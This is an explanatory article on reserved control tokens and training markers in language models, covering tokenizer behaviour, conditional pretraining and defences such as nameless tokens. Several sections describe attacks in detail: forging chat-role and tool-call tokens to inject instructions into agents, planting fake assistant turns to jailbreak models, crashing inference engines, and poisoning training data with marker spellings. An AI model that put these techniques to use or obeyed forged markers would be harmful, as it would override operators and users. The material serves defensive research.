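# Keeping Reserved Control Tokens Out of User Input

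## What reserved tokens and training markers are

A reserved token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the developer sets aside for control purposes, such as marking the end of a document or the point where a user's message stops and the model's answer begins. Ordinary text should never produce it. Chat products depend on reserved tokens to separate the instructions of the operator (the company or person running the application) from the user's text, because the model receives both in a single sequence.

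Some training methods also use control tokens as training markers, which are labels the developer attaches to each stretch of training text according to its kind or quality. The labels let the model learn from bad material (insults, leaked personal data, stories about AI systems deceiving their makers) without treating it as an example to follow. When the finished model runs, the developer supplies the label for good text or steers the output away from the label for bad text. But the model has also learned what goes with the bad label, so a user who can get that label into a prompt may be able to trigger the behaviour it marks. Keeping reserved tokens out of user input is meant to prevent this.

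Nearly all the evidence on how well the attempt works concerns the tokens that mark chat roles. Claims about training markers are mostly inferred from that evidence and from how the markers enter training.

### How text reaches the model

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with an integer. The pieces are called tokens and the integers are called token ids. A common word usually has its own entry in the vocabulary, while a rare name or a run of punctuation is split into several shorter pieces. These pieces are called ordinary subwords. They include single characters or bytes, so the tokenizer can represent any text with them.

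The model then uses each id to look up a row in a table, which has one row of learned numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's input vector, or embedding. Everything the model computes afterwards starts from these vectors and their order. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry, and the software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process.

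So what a string looks like on a screen matters only through the ids that the tokenizer makes of it. If the same characters can yield two different lists of ids, they can yield two different inputs. This is the fact on which the whole subject turns, and Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives a small demonstration of it. He used the tokenizer of Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and fed it one string: the model's assistant marker, which consists of the word "assistant" between two vertical bars and two angle brackets. With the default settings the tokenizer returned a single id, 32001. With one option switched on, named split_special_tokens, it returned six: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. (The id 29989 occurs twice because the vertical bar does.)

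The characters are the same in both cases, but the model's input differs. By default, the model fetches one vector from row 32001, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. With the option switched on, it fetches six vectors, which represent punctuation and two fragments of a word, and none of them comes from row 32001. Together the six still spell something that resembles a marker, and a model may react to the resemblance.

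The difference comes from a step that runs before normal splitting. A special-token matcher scans the string for the spellings of reserved tokens and turns each one it finds into its single id. The matcher works on characters alone, so it cannot distinguish a marker that the operator's software inserted from one that a user typed. Willison was passing on an explanation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the result to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The comparison is fair because in both cases a system mixes control signals and outside data in one string, then has to work out from the string alone which is which. Reserved ids allow the two to be kept separate, since the operator's software can place id 32001 directly and encode everything from outside as ordinary subwords, but Willison noted in 2024 that many implementations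 failed to do this.

### What a chat template does

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and a text. A chat template is the set of rules that turns this list into one token sequence. Suppose a user writes "Can you introduce yourself". In the format that Willison shows, the template puts down the user marker, a line break, the request, an end marker, another line break, and then the assistant marker. The model generates its reply from there. Answers repeatedly followed the assistant marker in its chat training, so an answer is the most probable continuation. When the model produces an end marker, the software stops generating. If the user writes again, the template formats the two finished messages and the new one in the same way, then adds a new assistant marker at the end.

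Only these markers separate the parties. The assistant's turn is whatever follows the assistant marker, and the model has no protected channel for it. If a user's request contains the spelling of that marker followed by a sentence of the user's own, and the matcher converts that spelling into the reserved token, the sequence will contain an extra assistant turn that the user wrote. The model then continues from a history in which it appears to have already agreed to something. The same holds for any untrusted span, meaning any part of the prompt whose characters someone other than the operator controls, such as a web page the application fetches or the result a software tool returns.

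### Markers on training text

Chat markers indicate who is speaking, while training markers indicate what kind of text the model is processing. Both are tokens with their own rows in the embedding table, and during training the model learns to associate each row with the text around its token.

The design that later work refers back to is from 2023. In Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the aim was to let a model see undesirable text during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a very large body of documents, while discouraging it from producing such text later. They called the method conditional training. It cuts every document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for computer code. An automatic scorer gives each segment x a reward R(x). If R(x) is at least some threshold t, the segment gets a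 "good" token in front of it; otherwise it gets a "bad" token. The model then trains in the usual way on the lengthened sequence, maximising

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

where π is the probability that the model assigns and each c is the good or bad token of the segment after it. To generate text, the developer starts the sequence with the good token and samples from π(· | good).

The researchers tried this on three tasks with small models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The reward for each task was the negative of a score: for toxicity, a classifier's estimate of how likely the sentence was to be toxic; for personal information, the number of detected items (email addresses, phone numbers and so on) per character; and for Python code, the number of style violations per character. In the last two tasks the threshold was zero, so "bad" meant a segment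 with at least one detected item or violation. A line of code with one misplaced space got the same token as a line that broke every rule in the style guide, so the bad token wouldn't necessarily call up severe violations.

Training with markers worked well on the paper's chosen measures. The average toxicity score of unprompted samples fell from 0.0141 for a normally trained model to 0.0011, and performance on downstream tasks mostly held up. Removing the offending documents was competitive on the alignment scores but reduced capability in two of the three tasks. The advantage of markers over filtering is that the model can still learn from the bad text.

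In a side experiment in the same work, Korbak and colleagues added the two tokens to a model halfway through pretraining. The tokens' new rows had no learned content, so the researchers set each to the average of all existing rows plus a little random noise. Alignment and capability both dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of further training. A reserved token gets its meaning only from training on the developer's labelled data.

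*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) marked harmful text with a single tag reading "potentially unsafe content" and had no counterpart for good text. A safety classifier picked out the unsafe segments, and the training pipeline inserted the tag into each one at random positions amounting to 5% of the sequence length, or about 100 copies in a 2,000-token passage. Of the three rates tested (3%, 5% and 10%), 5% gave the lowest attack success rate, measured here as the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

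Generation also differs from the 2023 recipe, which starts from a good token. Here, the software keeps several candidate continuations, checks the probability that the tag comes next in each, discards the half where that probability is highest, and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. This filters out harmful text because the model has learned to assign the tag a higher probability when text is turning harmful.

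In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the full package, which included the tag, reduced attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, measured after harmless further training on mathematics problems. On their own, rewritten versions of harmful text, refusal dialogues and moral-education material reduced it to 20.0%. The effect of timing is more relevant to markers. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the shorter training stage after pretraining, the rate after the mathematics training was around 30%, compared with around 8% when the tag was present throughout pretraining. Associations formed in pretraining seem to survive later training better than those formed in fine-tuning. This helps the developer, but it may be a drawback if outsiders can also use the association.

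A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), reuses the tag with a 5% chance of insertion at each token position. It describes the tag both as a special token and as "implemented as ordinary text". The second phrase may only mean that the tag sits in the data stream like any other token and needs no change to the training objective. The look-ahead step is simplest if the tag is one id, since the step reads a single next-token probability. But if a developer stored such a tag as ordinary subwords, it would have no reserved id to protect. Anyone could then reproduce the training input exactly by typing the tag, and the tokenizer settings that separate 32001 from its six-piece spelling would not prevent this.

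### Proposals to mark text about misbehaving AI

A more ambitious use of markers than labeling toxic sentences or sloppy code is to label text about AI itself. In the post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing under his pen name, argues that models may learn to deceive or seek power partly because their training data is full of descriptions of AI systems doing so. One remedy he proposes is conditional pretraining, which keeps these descriptions in the data but labels them with a marker, then runs the deployed model under the opposite label.

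The worry behind this has some experimental support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, then tested them on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the main question set. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, at about 1% of the data, raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The evidence that documents about misbehaving AI make models worse is weaker. On a second question set, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the ordinary model and the model trained on those documents both chose the misaligned option 40% of the time. After post-training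 (the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant), the model trained on those documents did slightly better than the ordinary one.

Tice and colleagues did not mark their misbehaviour documents, so their results help explain why one might mark such documents but don't test marking itself. They did test a marker for favourable content. Late in pretraining, they introduced a new token that appeared only in favourable contexts within fictional stories, then prompted the model with the statement that it was that token. Misalignment fell somewhat compared with the ordinary model, but by less than with the synthetic documents. The team attributed the smaller effect to the stories being long and containing little relevant detail. They hope that a model could have full, unfiltered knowledge of how AI systems go wrong while its own behaviour settles on an unrelated character.

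No published model in this line of work yet uses a single reserved token to mean "AI misbehaviour follows". Such a token would group scheming, sabotage and deception under one id, whereas they are now scattered through the corpus with no particular label.

### What a user could do with the bad marker

Conditional training creates a risk because its loss treats the good and bad labels alike. The model practices predicting bad segments after the bad token in proportion to their share of the data, and a model that has learned the task well approximates both π(· | bad) and π(· | good). The developer uses only π(· | good), but an attacker who can get the bad token into the sequence can end a prompt with it and condition the model to write bad text, without any clever wording.

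The argument is looser for the Maini tag. The tag appeared only in segments that the classifier had flagged as unsafe, so the text that followed it in training was always flagged. But the tags were inserted at one position in twenty, so a prompt with a single copy looks unlike anything from training. The developers also meant the tag as a warning that would make the model more careful, and they included tagged examples in the instruction-tuning data to preserve that meaning. Pasting the tag into a prompt could plausibly produce harmful text, a refusal, or no visible effect.

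None of these papers reports the obvious test of putting the bad marker in the prompt and scoring the output. Korbak and colleagues came closest. They had another language model write adversarial prompts over ten rounds, using the most effective ones as examples for the next round. The most effective prompt against the normally trained model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditionally trained model. But the target model always received the good token before the adversarial prompt, and the software stopped it from emitting the bad token. The experiment therefore measured robustness against someone who can write anything except the marker. Maini and colleagues tested with harmful requests and harmful half-finished sentences, and the evaluations that Sam and colleagues set out add adversarial suffixes, which are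 strings that an algorithm optimises to make the model comply. Neither set of tests includes prompting with the tag.

The closest evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a related method in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction that accounts for the behaviour, so that the model does not adopt it generally. In experiments on three datasets, including one of insecure code, this prevented broad misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, but the instruction then triggered it, as did some innocent prompts of a similar form. Applying this result to training markers is an inference, because the instruction was in plain words rather than a reserved token and the experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The result suggests that a label that keeps bad behaviour out of a model's default responses can also trigger that behaviour, and that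 the trigger need not match the training label exactly.

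## What attackers gained where the barrier was missing

The papers that introduced training markers did not test what happens when an outsider supplies the bad marker. Since 2024, other researchers have repeatedly run that test with chat-role tokens, and some have also forged the tokens that mark tool calls and images. A forged marker is the spelling of a reserved token, or an imitation of it, placed in text that someone other than the operator controls. The attackers in these studies wanted to speak with more authority than they had, make the model continue a reply it never gave, or crash the software that runs the model.

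### Speaking as a more trusted party

An agent is a language model that can call software tools, for example to search the web or open an email. The results go into its prompt, so anyone who can write to a web page or send an email can include an instruction that the agent may follow. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Developers try to prevent it by training models to rank the operator's system prompt highest, followed by the user, the assistant's own earlier turns, and finally tool results. A forged role marker inside a tool result can move an attacker's text from the lowest rank to the highest. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, groups such forgeries under "Structural Spoofing" because they work by changing the text's apparent source.

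*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forging role markers helps an attacker who controls only the content of one tool result and sees neither the user's request nor the agent's prompts. It compared an ordinary plain-text injection with the same malicious instruction inside role markers forged in the target model's format. One of its two benchmarks, AgentDojo, simulates agents that handle workplace messages, travel bookings and bank accounts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the injected task.

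Forged markers raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models (models whose learned parameters anyone can download) from 5.18% to 32.05% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent. The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, obeyed 0.3% of plain injections but 51.4% of those with forged markers, and Llama-4's rate rose from 1.0% to 17.2%. Grok-2's rate barely changed on InjecAgent, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its template, which has only a light separator between roles, and suggest that clear delimiters give a forgery more authority. The evidence for that is mixed, since Grok-2's rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.1% to 19.3%.

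Models often did worse on the user's own task as well. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of the legitimate AgentDojo tasks under plain injection but 35.0% under forged markers.

Forged markers also let an attacker put into a single tool result an invented conversation in which a user asks for the harmful action and an assistant goes along with it. When the researchers labelled the speakers in plain text, such conversations succeeded 13.8% of the time on average across both benchmarks. Replacing the labels with forged role markers, while keeping the words the same, raised this to 45.6%.

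Some templates also contain tool-protocol tokens, which mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning blocks. Forging the tool-call tokens in addition to the role markers raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 36.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 54.8% to 69.4% for Qwen-3, but lowered it slightly for GPT-oss, from 51.4% to 47.4%.

Tool results are the weak point partly because strangers can write them. Someone who forges a marker in a chat window mostly affects their own conversation, but a tool result can contain text from anyone with a web page or an email address, and it arrives in the session of a user whose files and accounts the agent can reach. Tool results also rank lowest, so a false label can raise their authority the most. An operator who encodes user messages as ordinary subwords but leaves tool output to the default special-token matcher has protected only the less dangerous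 input.

An attacker also has to guess which model is behind the agent. Chang and colleagues tested wrong guesses by attacking each model with the templates of the others and of a seventh model, Gemma-3, and found the attack much weaker. Across the 34 mismatched pairings they report for AgentDojo, the success rate averages about 9%, compared with 5% for plain injection and 32% for the right template. More than half of that 9% comes from one susceptible target, Qwen-3. On InjecAgent, most mismatched pairings did no better than plain injection. The contrast there was clearest for GLM-4.5, where the model's own template succeeded 57.2% of the time and no other template exceeded 0.3%.

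Borrowed templates worked surprisingly well against some closed models, whose own templates are secret. GPT-4o followed 6.4% of plain injections on AgentDojo and 40.1% of those in the GPT-oss format. Grok-3's rate rose from 8.2% to 37.0% when the attacker used Grok-2's published template. The researchers infer that closed models use formats close to those of their open relatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant. Five of the seven borrowed templates did worse against it on AgentDojo than plain injection, and the Gemma format raised success only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Keeping a template secret therefore gives a developer some protection, but not if the developer has published a related model with a similar template.

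Chang and colleagues tried the usual defences of warning the model about injected instructions, putting delimiters around the data, and repeating the user's request after the tool result. On both models they tested (Qwen-3 and Grok-3), forged markers succeeded more often against these defences than plain injection did against no defence. Separate detector programs reduced the success rate, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged anything in it, so the agent often could not finish the user's task.

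These results all measure the combined effect of a forgery's two parts, the reserved id and text that looks like a role boundary. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) attributes most of that effect to the id, based on its experiments.

### Passing off user text as the model's own reply

In the other well-documented class of attack, the attacker is the user, who tries to jailbreak the model, meaning to get it to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. The user forges an assistant turn so that the model appears to have already begun to comply, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation.

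Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, traced this to a mismatch. Fine-tuning teaches the model a rigid template, but users don't have to follow it. They examined two ways of exploiting this. In one, the user's message runs on into the assistant's turn. In the other, the prompt reaches the model with the template's control tokens missing or replaced. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of eight models, four open (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and four commercial (GPT-3.5, Gemini, Claude-2.1 and Claude-3). They scored the answers in two ways, by looking for stock refusal phrases and with a safety classifier. The figures below come from the classifier, which is the better guide because an answer without a refusal phrase can still be harmless.

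Llama-3 gave no harmful answers when the researchers made the requests directly. When they planted the start of a reply, it gave harmful answers to between 84.2% and 94.1% of them, depending on how they wrote the planted text. Llama-2 had the lowest rates among the open models, at 20.8% to 36.4%, and Claude-3 ranged from 11.0% to 48.1%. Omitting the template's tokens also worked on some models. It raised Llama-3's rate from zero to 50.0%, although the prompt contained no forged markers, so part of the model's good behaviour depended on the usual tokens being present. This variant requires control over the entire formatted prompt, which an ordinary chat window does not give. The researchers could not test it on Gemini or Claude because those services had no interface for it.

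These models are old, and the figures are best taken as history. The tests of defences are still informative, although Jiang and colleagues ran them only on Vicuna 7B. They chose it because the attacks had the highest average success on it among the four open models. Self-Reminder adds a system prompt that instructs the model to behave responsibly. SafeDecoding changes how the software picks each next token to make unsafe continuations less likely. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks. Jiang and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following on which higher scores are better.

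| Defence | Harmful answers, control tokens removed | Harmful answers, fixed reply planted | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 16.3% | 63.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 90.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes over the data | 2.6% | 23.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes over the data | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.02 |

Only adversarial training worked, and the longer version lowered the model's MT-Bench score by 0.26 points. Jiang and colleagues consider this a serious loss, equivalent to falling from roughly the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to below that of the 7-billion one. The other two defences also lowered the score, and SafeDecoding lowered it more than adversarial training did while giving no protection against the fixed planted reply. The researchers trained on 60% of their attack examples and tested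 on the other 40%, so the near-zero attack success rates are weak evidence about kinds of attack that were not used in training.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Virtual Context* that adding special tokens to four existing jailbreak methods raised their success rates by about 40% across several models. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) built a jailbreak around injected special tokens in *MetaBreak* and found that it worked on hosted services as well as in the laboratory.

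Zhu and colleagues measured what happens when the platform filters out every special token that the user supplies. None of the three defences that Jiang and colleagues tried on Vicuna does this. Average attack success on four open-weight models fell by 35.6 percentage points, to 26.4%. It fell by 48.2 points for Llama-3.3, 43.0 for Phi-4, 35.3 for Gemma-2 and 15.9 for Qwen-2.5. The filter needs no retraining, so it avoids the lower MT-Bench scores that come with adversarial training, but a crude filter may delete text that a user had good reason to type.

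Not all of the remaining 26.4% comes from successful attacks. The benchmark includes requests as mild as drafting a lease for a house in New Jersey, and models may answer some of those without any trick. Still, a filter that looks for exact spellings misses some text that can pass for a marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) covers imitations that work without the reserved ID.

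### Crashing the serving software

Reserved tokens can also affect ordinary program code, such as the inference engine, the software that collects requests, runs them on graphics processors and returns the answers. Models that accept pictures or video use reserved tokens to mark where the visual material belongs in the sequence. The engine looks for these tokens and prepares the matching data. If a user's text can produce such a token, the engine may look for data that doesn't exist.

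At the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Injection*, used control tokens in user input to attack three engines. The attacker needs no special access and no knowledge of the model beyond its published list of tokens. A single text-only request crashed vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, and another crashed Ollama, a program for running models locally, through an out-of-bounds memory access. With Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, one request corrupted the engine's state and the next crashed the graphics worker. They also demonstrated the problem on commercial platforms, including Google Vertex AI, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia's NIM. One engine can serve hundreds of customers at once, so a crash may cut off other customers too.

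The speakers had reported the flaws in July and August 2025. According to their slides, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the vLLM project had fixed them by the time of the talk. SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's text-generation server had not responded, and MLX's developers had replied that the problem was not a vulnerability. Meta classed it as "Self-Dos", presumably because it judged that attackers could deny service only to themselves.

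The vLLM flaw has a confirmed public identifier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a vulnerability database entry from May 2026, describes the same fault. Text that spells out image or video placeholders makes vLLM index into an empty list, and the error can terminate the worker process. Versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 are vulnerable, yet the slides already listed vLLM as fixed in 2025. Perhaps the earlier fix was partial or the slides were premature, but the records don't explain the discrepancy. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), another public entry for the flaw, credits the two Black Hat speakers and notes that in some deployments capacity stays reduced until someone restarts the worker by hand.

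The entries are internally inconsistent on severity, which is "high" in the description but medium in the formal score (6.5 out of 10). This may be partly because the score assumes the attacker has a basic account, whereas no login is necessary according to the description. The score includes an impact on availability only, not on confidentiality or integrity. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), the field for known exploitation was "none" on 13 May 2026.

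The confirmed harm is an outage. Ding and colleagues built a program that sent the engines many automatically generated inputs to find a way to read or alter other users' conversations, but it found none. They tested without the engines' source code and said the question needed deeper research. The talk's abstract, in Thinkst's catalogue entry *Token Injection* (2025), also lists manipulation of inference among the possible effects, but the slides contain no case of it across users.

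They blame defaults more than any one bug for how common the hole was. Hugging Face's tools already include a protection, but by the slides' estimate almost no open models use it. According to a note on one slide, the inference frameworks won't start with the protection switched on. If that is right, many operators could not have closed the hole by changing a setting and needed a fix from the engine's developers.

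### What carries over to training markers

The forged tokens in these attacks marked chat roles, tool calls, reasoning blocks or visual input. No user in these cases triggered a labelled behaviour by typing its training marker. This offers little reassurance, because no published model yet has a misbehaviour token for attackers to target.

The findings on how a forged marker gets in apply most directly to the bad marker. A special-token matcher works from a list of spellings. If a developer adds the bad marker to the list that holds the chat tokens, any route that converts a typed assistant marker to its reserved id will convert a typed bad marker too. The crashes are less relevant because they happened when engine code acted on placeholder tokens, and a training marker normally has meaning only inside the model's weights. A developer who writes serving code that counts or reacts to the marker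 would reintroduce the risk of crashes.

It is much harder to say how strongly a forged training marker would affect a model. Models learn to follow role markers in chat training, where the markers frame every message. Korbak and colleagues also put a good or bad token before every segment of text, but they did so in pretraining, and a model normally goes through a lot of chat training before release. If the bad marker never appears in that later stage, its effect may weaken, or it may survive, as the safety tag of Maini and colleagues did through further training on mathematics. An attacker would also gain something different, because a forged system message can give a specific order, such as to make a bank transfer, while a bad marker only makes a certain kind of text more likely.

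Borrowed chat templates worked against closed models because developers' chat formats resemble one another. The same approach probably would not work with training markers, which have no common format to copy. A developer could keep a marker's spelling secret as long as the tokenizer stays private, but releasing the model openly would reveal it because the vocabulary is released too.

The 2024 finding that may matter most for conditional training is that Llama-3 lost much of its caution when its usual chat tokens were absent, without anyone forging a token. A conditionally trained model is designed to behave better after the good marker than without it, so an attacker might gain something by displacing the good marker, without using the bad one. A barrier that only stops users from typing reserved tokens would not prevent this, though the risk is inferred from results on chat tokens.

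## Reserving a token for the marker

Developers have to choose the marker's form before pretraining starts, because Korbak and colleagues saw alignment and capability drop when they added their two tokens halfway through. Developers can write the marker in ordinary words, which any user can type, or give it a reserved id, which whoever runs the tokenizer can keep out of user input.

### Ordinary words or a reserved id

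Plain text is a common choice for labels that seem harmless. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" in front of each document. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes a longer readable label that gives each example's content type, language, domain and source. Plain text requires no changes to the tokenizer and allows an unlimited number of labels, which matters when the labels are web addresses.

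A user who types Wikipedia's address may get text that reads like Wikipedia, which does little harm. But the same training labels every site in the corpus, including any abusive forums, so a developer who only wanted faster training may end up with many markers for bad text that anyone can type. This is an inference from how the method works, and the effect may fade in later chat training.

The French AI company Mistral replaced the text tags in its chat format with reserved ids. *Tokenization*, a page of Mistral's developer documentation, gives efficiency as one of three reasons. The tokenizer could split each of the older tags marking the user's turn into three tokens, while a reserved id takes one. The saving would be larger for the safety tag of Maini and colleagues, which appears about 100 times in a flagged passage of 2,000 tokens. If each copy took six tokens, as the Phi-3 assistant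 marker does when split, the tags would lengthen the passage by 30%, compared with 5% if each copy took one.

Another reason is that a tokenizer may split text differently depending on the text next to it, and models predict badly after splits that were rare in training. Mistral's example is "http" followed by "s", when the training text had "https" as one token. A reserved id keeps the marker separate from the text around it.

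The last reason is security. A user can type a textual tag inside a message and create a false boundary. According to Mistral, control tokens "do not exist in the string spectrum, existing only as a token ID", so a user cannot inject them.

Tokenizers ought to work that way, but deployed ones don't by default. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, and every one turned the typed spelling of a control token into its reserved id. Mistral's own Ministral-3-8B was one of the five models they then attacked with forged turns. A reserved id makes it possible to keep users from producing the marker, which can't be done when the marker is made of ordinary words, but the operator still has to configure the software to do it.

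### Where the id comes from

A tokenizer's ordinary vocabulary comes from an algorithm that repeatedly merges frequent sequences of characters. Control tokens are listed separately and numbered after that vocabulary. *Key Concepts*, in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, counts 151,643 learned tokens and 151,646 in total. Numbering starts at zero, so the first id after the learned tokens is 151643, which Qwen assigns to its end-of-document token. Merging can't produce this token, so it enters a sequence only through a special-token matcher or software that writes the id directly.

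A developer who needs an id for a marker can add an entry at the top of this list or use one that the tokenizer's makers left empty. Adding an entry to an existing model requires a new row in both its embedding table and its output layer. An empty slot normally has those rows already. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the Qwen-7B model, mentions 205 spare tokens, named extra_0 to extra_204, that developers may use as they wish. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small open models to produce a "red flag" token whenever a reply was harmful. All three models came with unused reserved tokens, so the team repurposed one.

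The disadvantage of a spare slot is that its spelling is already public. Qwen's tokenizer now converts the spellings of all known special tokens, including the spare ones, into the tokens themselves by default. If a developer used extra_7 for a bad marker, anyone who had read the documentation could type it.

### What the "special" flag changes

In the tokenizer library of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, each added token has a setting named "special". Hugging Face's *Added Tokens* gives its default as false. According to the copy of the library's code on GeneNetwork, a genetics research site, the setting defines whether the tokenizer should skip the token when it turns ids back into text. This description is narrower than the name, which suggests that the setting decides whether the tokenizer treats the string as a control token.

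The matcher finds added tokens whether or not they have the flag, so a marker without it is still a single id. But the split_special_tokens option that separated Willison's two encodings covers only flagged tokens. Yang and colleagues found that even with the option on, 56.6% of their tokenizers still let typed text produce some control token. Typed text could also produce an unflagged bad marker, and the marker would appear in the text the user sees if the model ever produced it.

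A related setting, "normalized", controls whether the matcher looks for the token in the raw text or in a cleaned-up version, such as one in lower case. By default, the matcher uses the cleaned-up version for ordinary added tokens and the raw text for special ones. If the tokenizer lowercases text, a marker added as an ordinary token can therefore match several typed spellings. For a bad marker, the safer choice is to add it as a special token and leave normalization off.

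### Why a secret spelling protects little

A long random name for the marker, even if kept secret, can't replace these measures once the developer publishes the tokenizer file, which lists every added token with its spelling and id. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker knows every control token of an open model. Published papers can also reveal the name, as Korbak's and Maini's did for their markers.

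The marker doesn't need a spelling, because the model receives only the token's id. Qwen describes the spellings of its control tokens as "only meant for ease of reference". Yang and colleagues build on this with what they call a nameless token, a vocabulary entry that has an id and an input vector but no string that any encoder will convert to it. They designed it for chat markers, but it should suit a training marker at least as well, because the training pipeline and the serving software can both write the id as a number, and no person needs to type it.

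### Marker spellings in the training corpus

Web pages about language models often quote control tokens in tutorials, bug reports and code. If the matcher is on when the developer encodes the corpus, each quotation becomes a real control token in the middle of the text. Qwen's note gives the example of a line of Python that prints the end-of-document marker. With the matcher off, the line is encoded as eight ordinary ids, including those for the fragments "endo", "ft" and "ext". With the matcher on, it is encoded as four ids, and the third is 151643, which marks the end of the document even though the marker was only quoted.

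The same mistake with a training marker changes what the marker means. For example, a blog post about conditional training might contain the sentence "The team put X before each insult", where X is the spelling of the bad marker. The sentence is harmless, so the scorer rates it good and the pipeline should put the good marker in front. If G and B are the reserved ids of the good and bad markers, what the model trains on depends on how the pipeline inserts its own markers and whether the matcher runs.

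| Pipeline | Sequence the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Encode the text with the matcher off, then insert the marker as an id | G, "The team put", X in ordinary subwords, "before each insult" |
| Write the marker into the text, then encode with the matcher on | G, "The team put", B, "before each insult" |
| Write the marker into the text, then encode with the matcher off | the good marker in ordinary subwords, "The team put", X in ordinary subwords, "before each insult" |

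Only the first row is right. In the second, the model learns that harmless commentary can follow B and that B can appear in the middle of a sentence. In the third, the reserved ids never occur, and the model learns a marker made of ordinary text that anyone can type. A developer could easily make this third mistake with a safe tokenizer. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, part of a library for fine-tuning models, the encode function turns every marker spelling into ordinary subwords without raising an error, and a comment warns developers to call it only on strings without special tokens. After encoding the text, the function adds its own start and end markers as ids, as in the first row.

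Dilution matters more when the marker is rare. Korbak and colleagues put a marker before nearly every sentence, so a few thousand quotations would be a negligible share of its millions of uses. A marker for text about misbehaving AI might label far fewer documents. If it labelled 20,000 documents and 1,000 other pages quoted its spelling once each, nearly 5% of its appearances would be false. Those pages would mostly be discussions of AI training, so the errors would be concentrated in that subject. Somebody could also publish vile text with the good marker's spelling in front of it, hoping that the next model learns the wrong association. These are inferences, since the published marker experiments don't measure the effect of quoted spellings.

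Choosing a string that appears nowhere in the corpus helps for only one model, because web pages about that model will quote the string before the next one is trained. Qwen's tokenizer can also raise an error when the text contains a forbidden string, which would let a developer find the affected documents. A simpler check is to count how often the marker's id appears in the finished data and compare that with the number the pipeline inserted.

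The corpus also needs some text with no marker. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved capability with a negligible loss of alignment. They suspect that unmarked text is unfamiliar to a model trained only on marked text. Similarly, the metadata experiment left out labels for the last 10% of training because models trained only on labelled documents did worse without labels. But a random 1% includes bad sentences in their usual proportion, so the response to an unmarked prompt may draw on a mixture of good and bad text. A developer could instead leave only high-scoring sentences unmarked, though this is untested.

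### Keeping the marker out of the output

In conditional training, the model learns to predict the markers along with the rest of the text, so the trained model will produce them unless something stops it. Any marker clutters the output, but a marker for bad text would also make the model continue as if the developer had asked for bad text.

Korbak and colleagues prevented this in two ways. For toxicity and personal information, they set the probability of both markers to zero at every step, so the software could never pick either. For Python style, they blocked only the bad marker. The model could still write the good marker before each new line of code, as in its training data, and the researchers deleted those markers afterwards. They don't explain the difference, but repeating the good marker on every line probably kept the model writing well-styled code through a long program. When they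 tested whether the code worked, they blocked both markers.

Another approach is not to train the model to produce the marker. The metadata experiment computed the training loss only on the document's own tokens, after preliminary runs in which training on the label slightly hurt later performance. The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* did the same after about 3.8 trillion tokens. With M for the label and x₁, x₂, … for the document, the loss becomes

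L = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so the model reads M when it predicts the document but is no longer trained to predict M itself. A reserved marker under this loss would never be a correct answer in training, and its probability should sink very low. Blocking it as well costs almost nothing.

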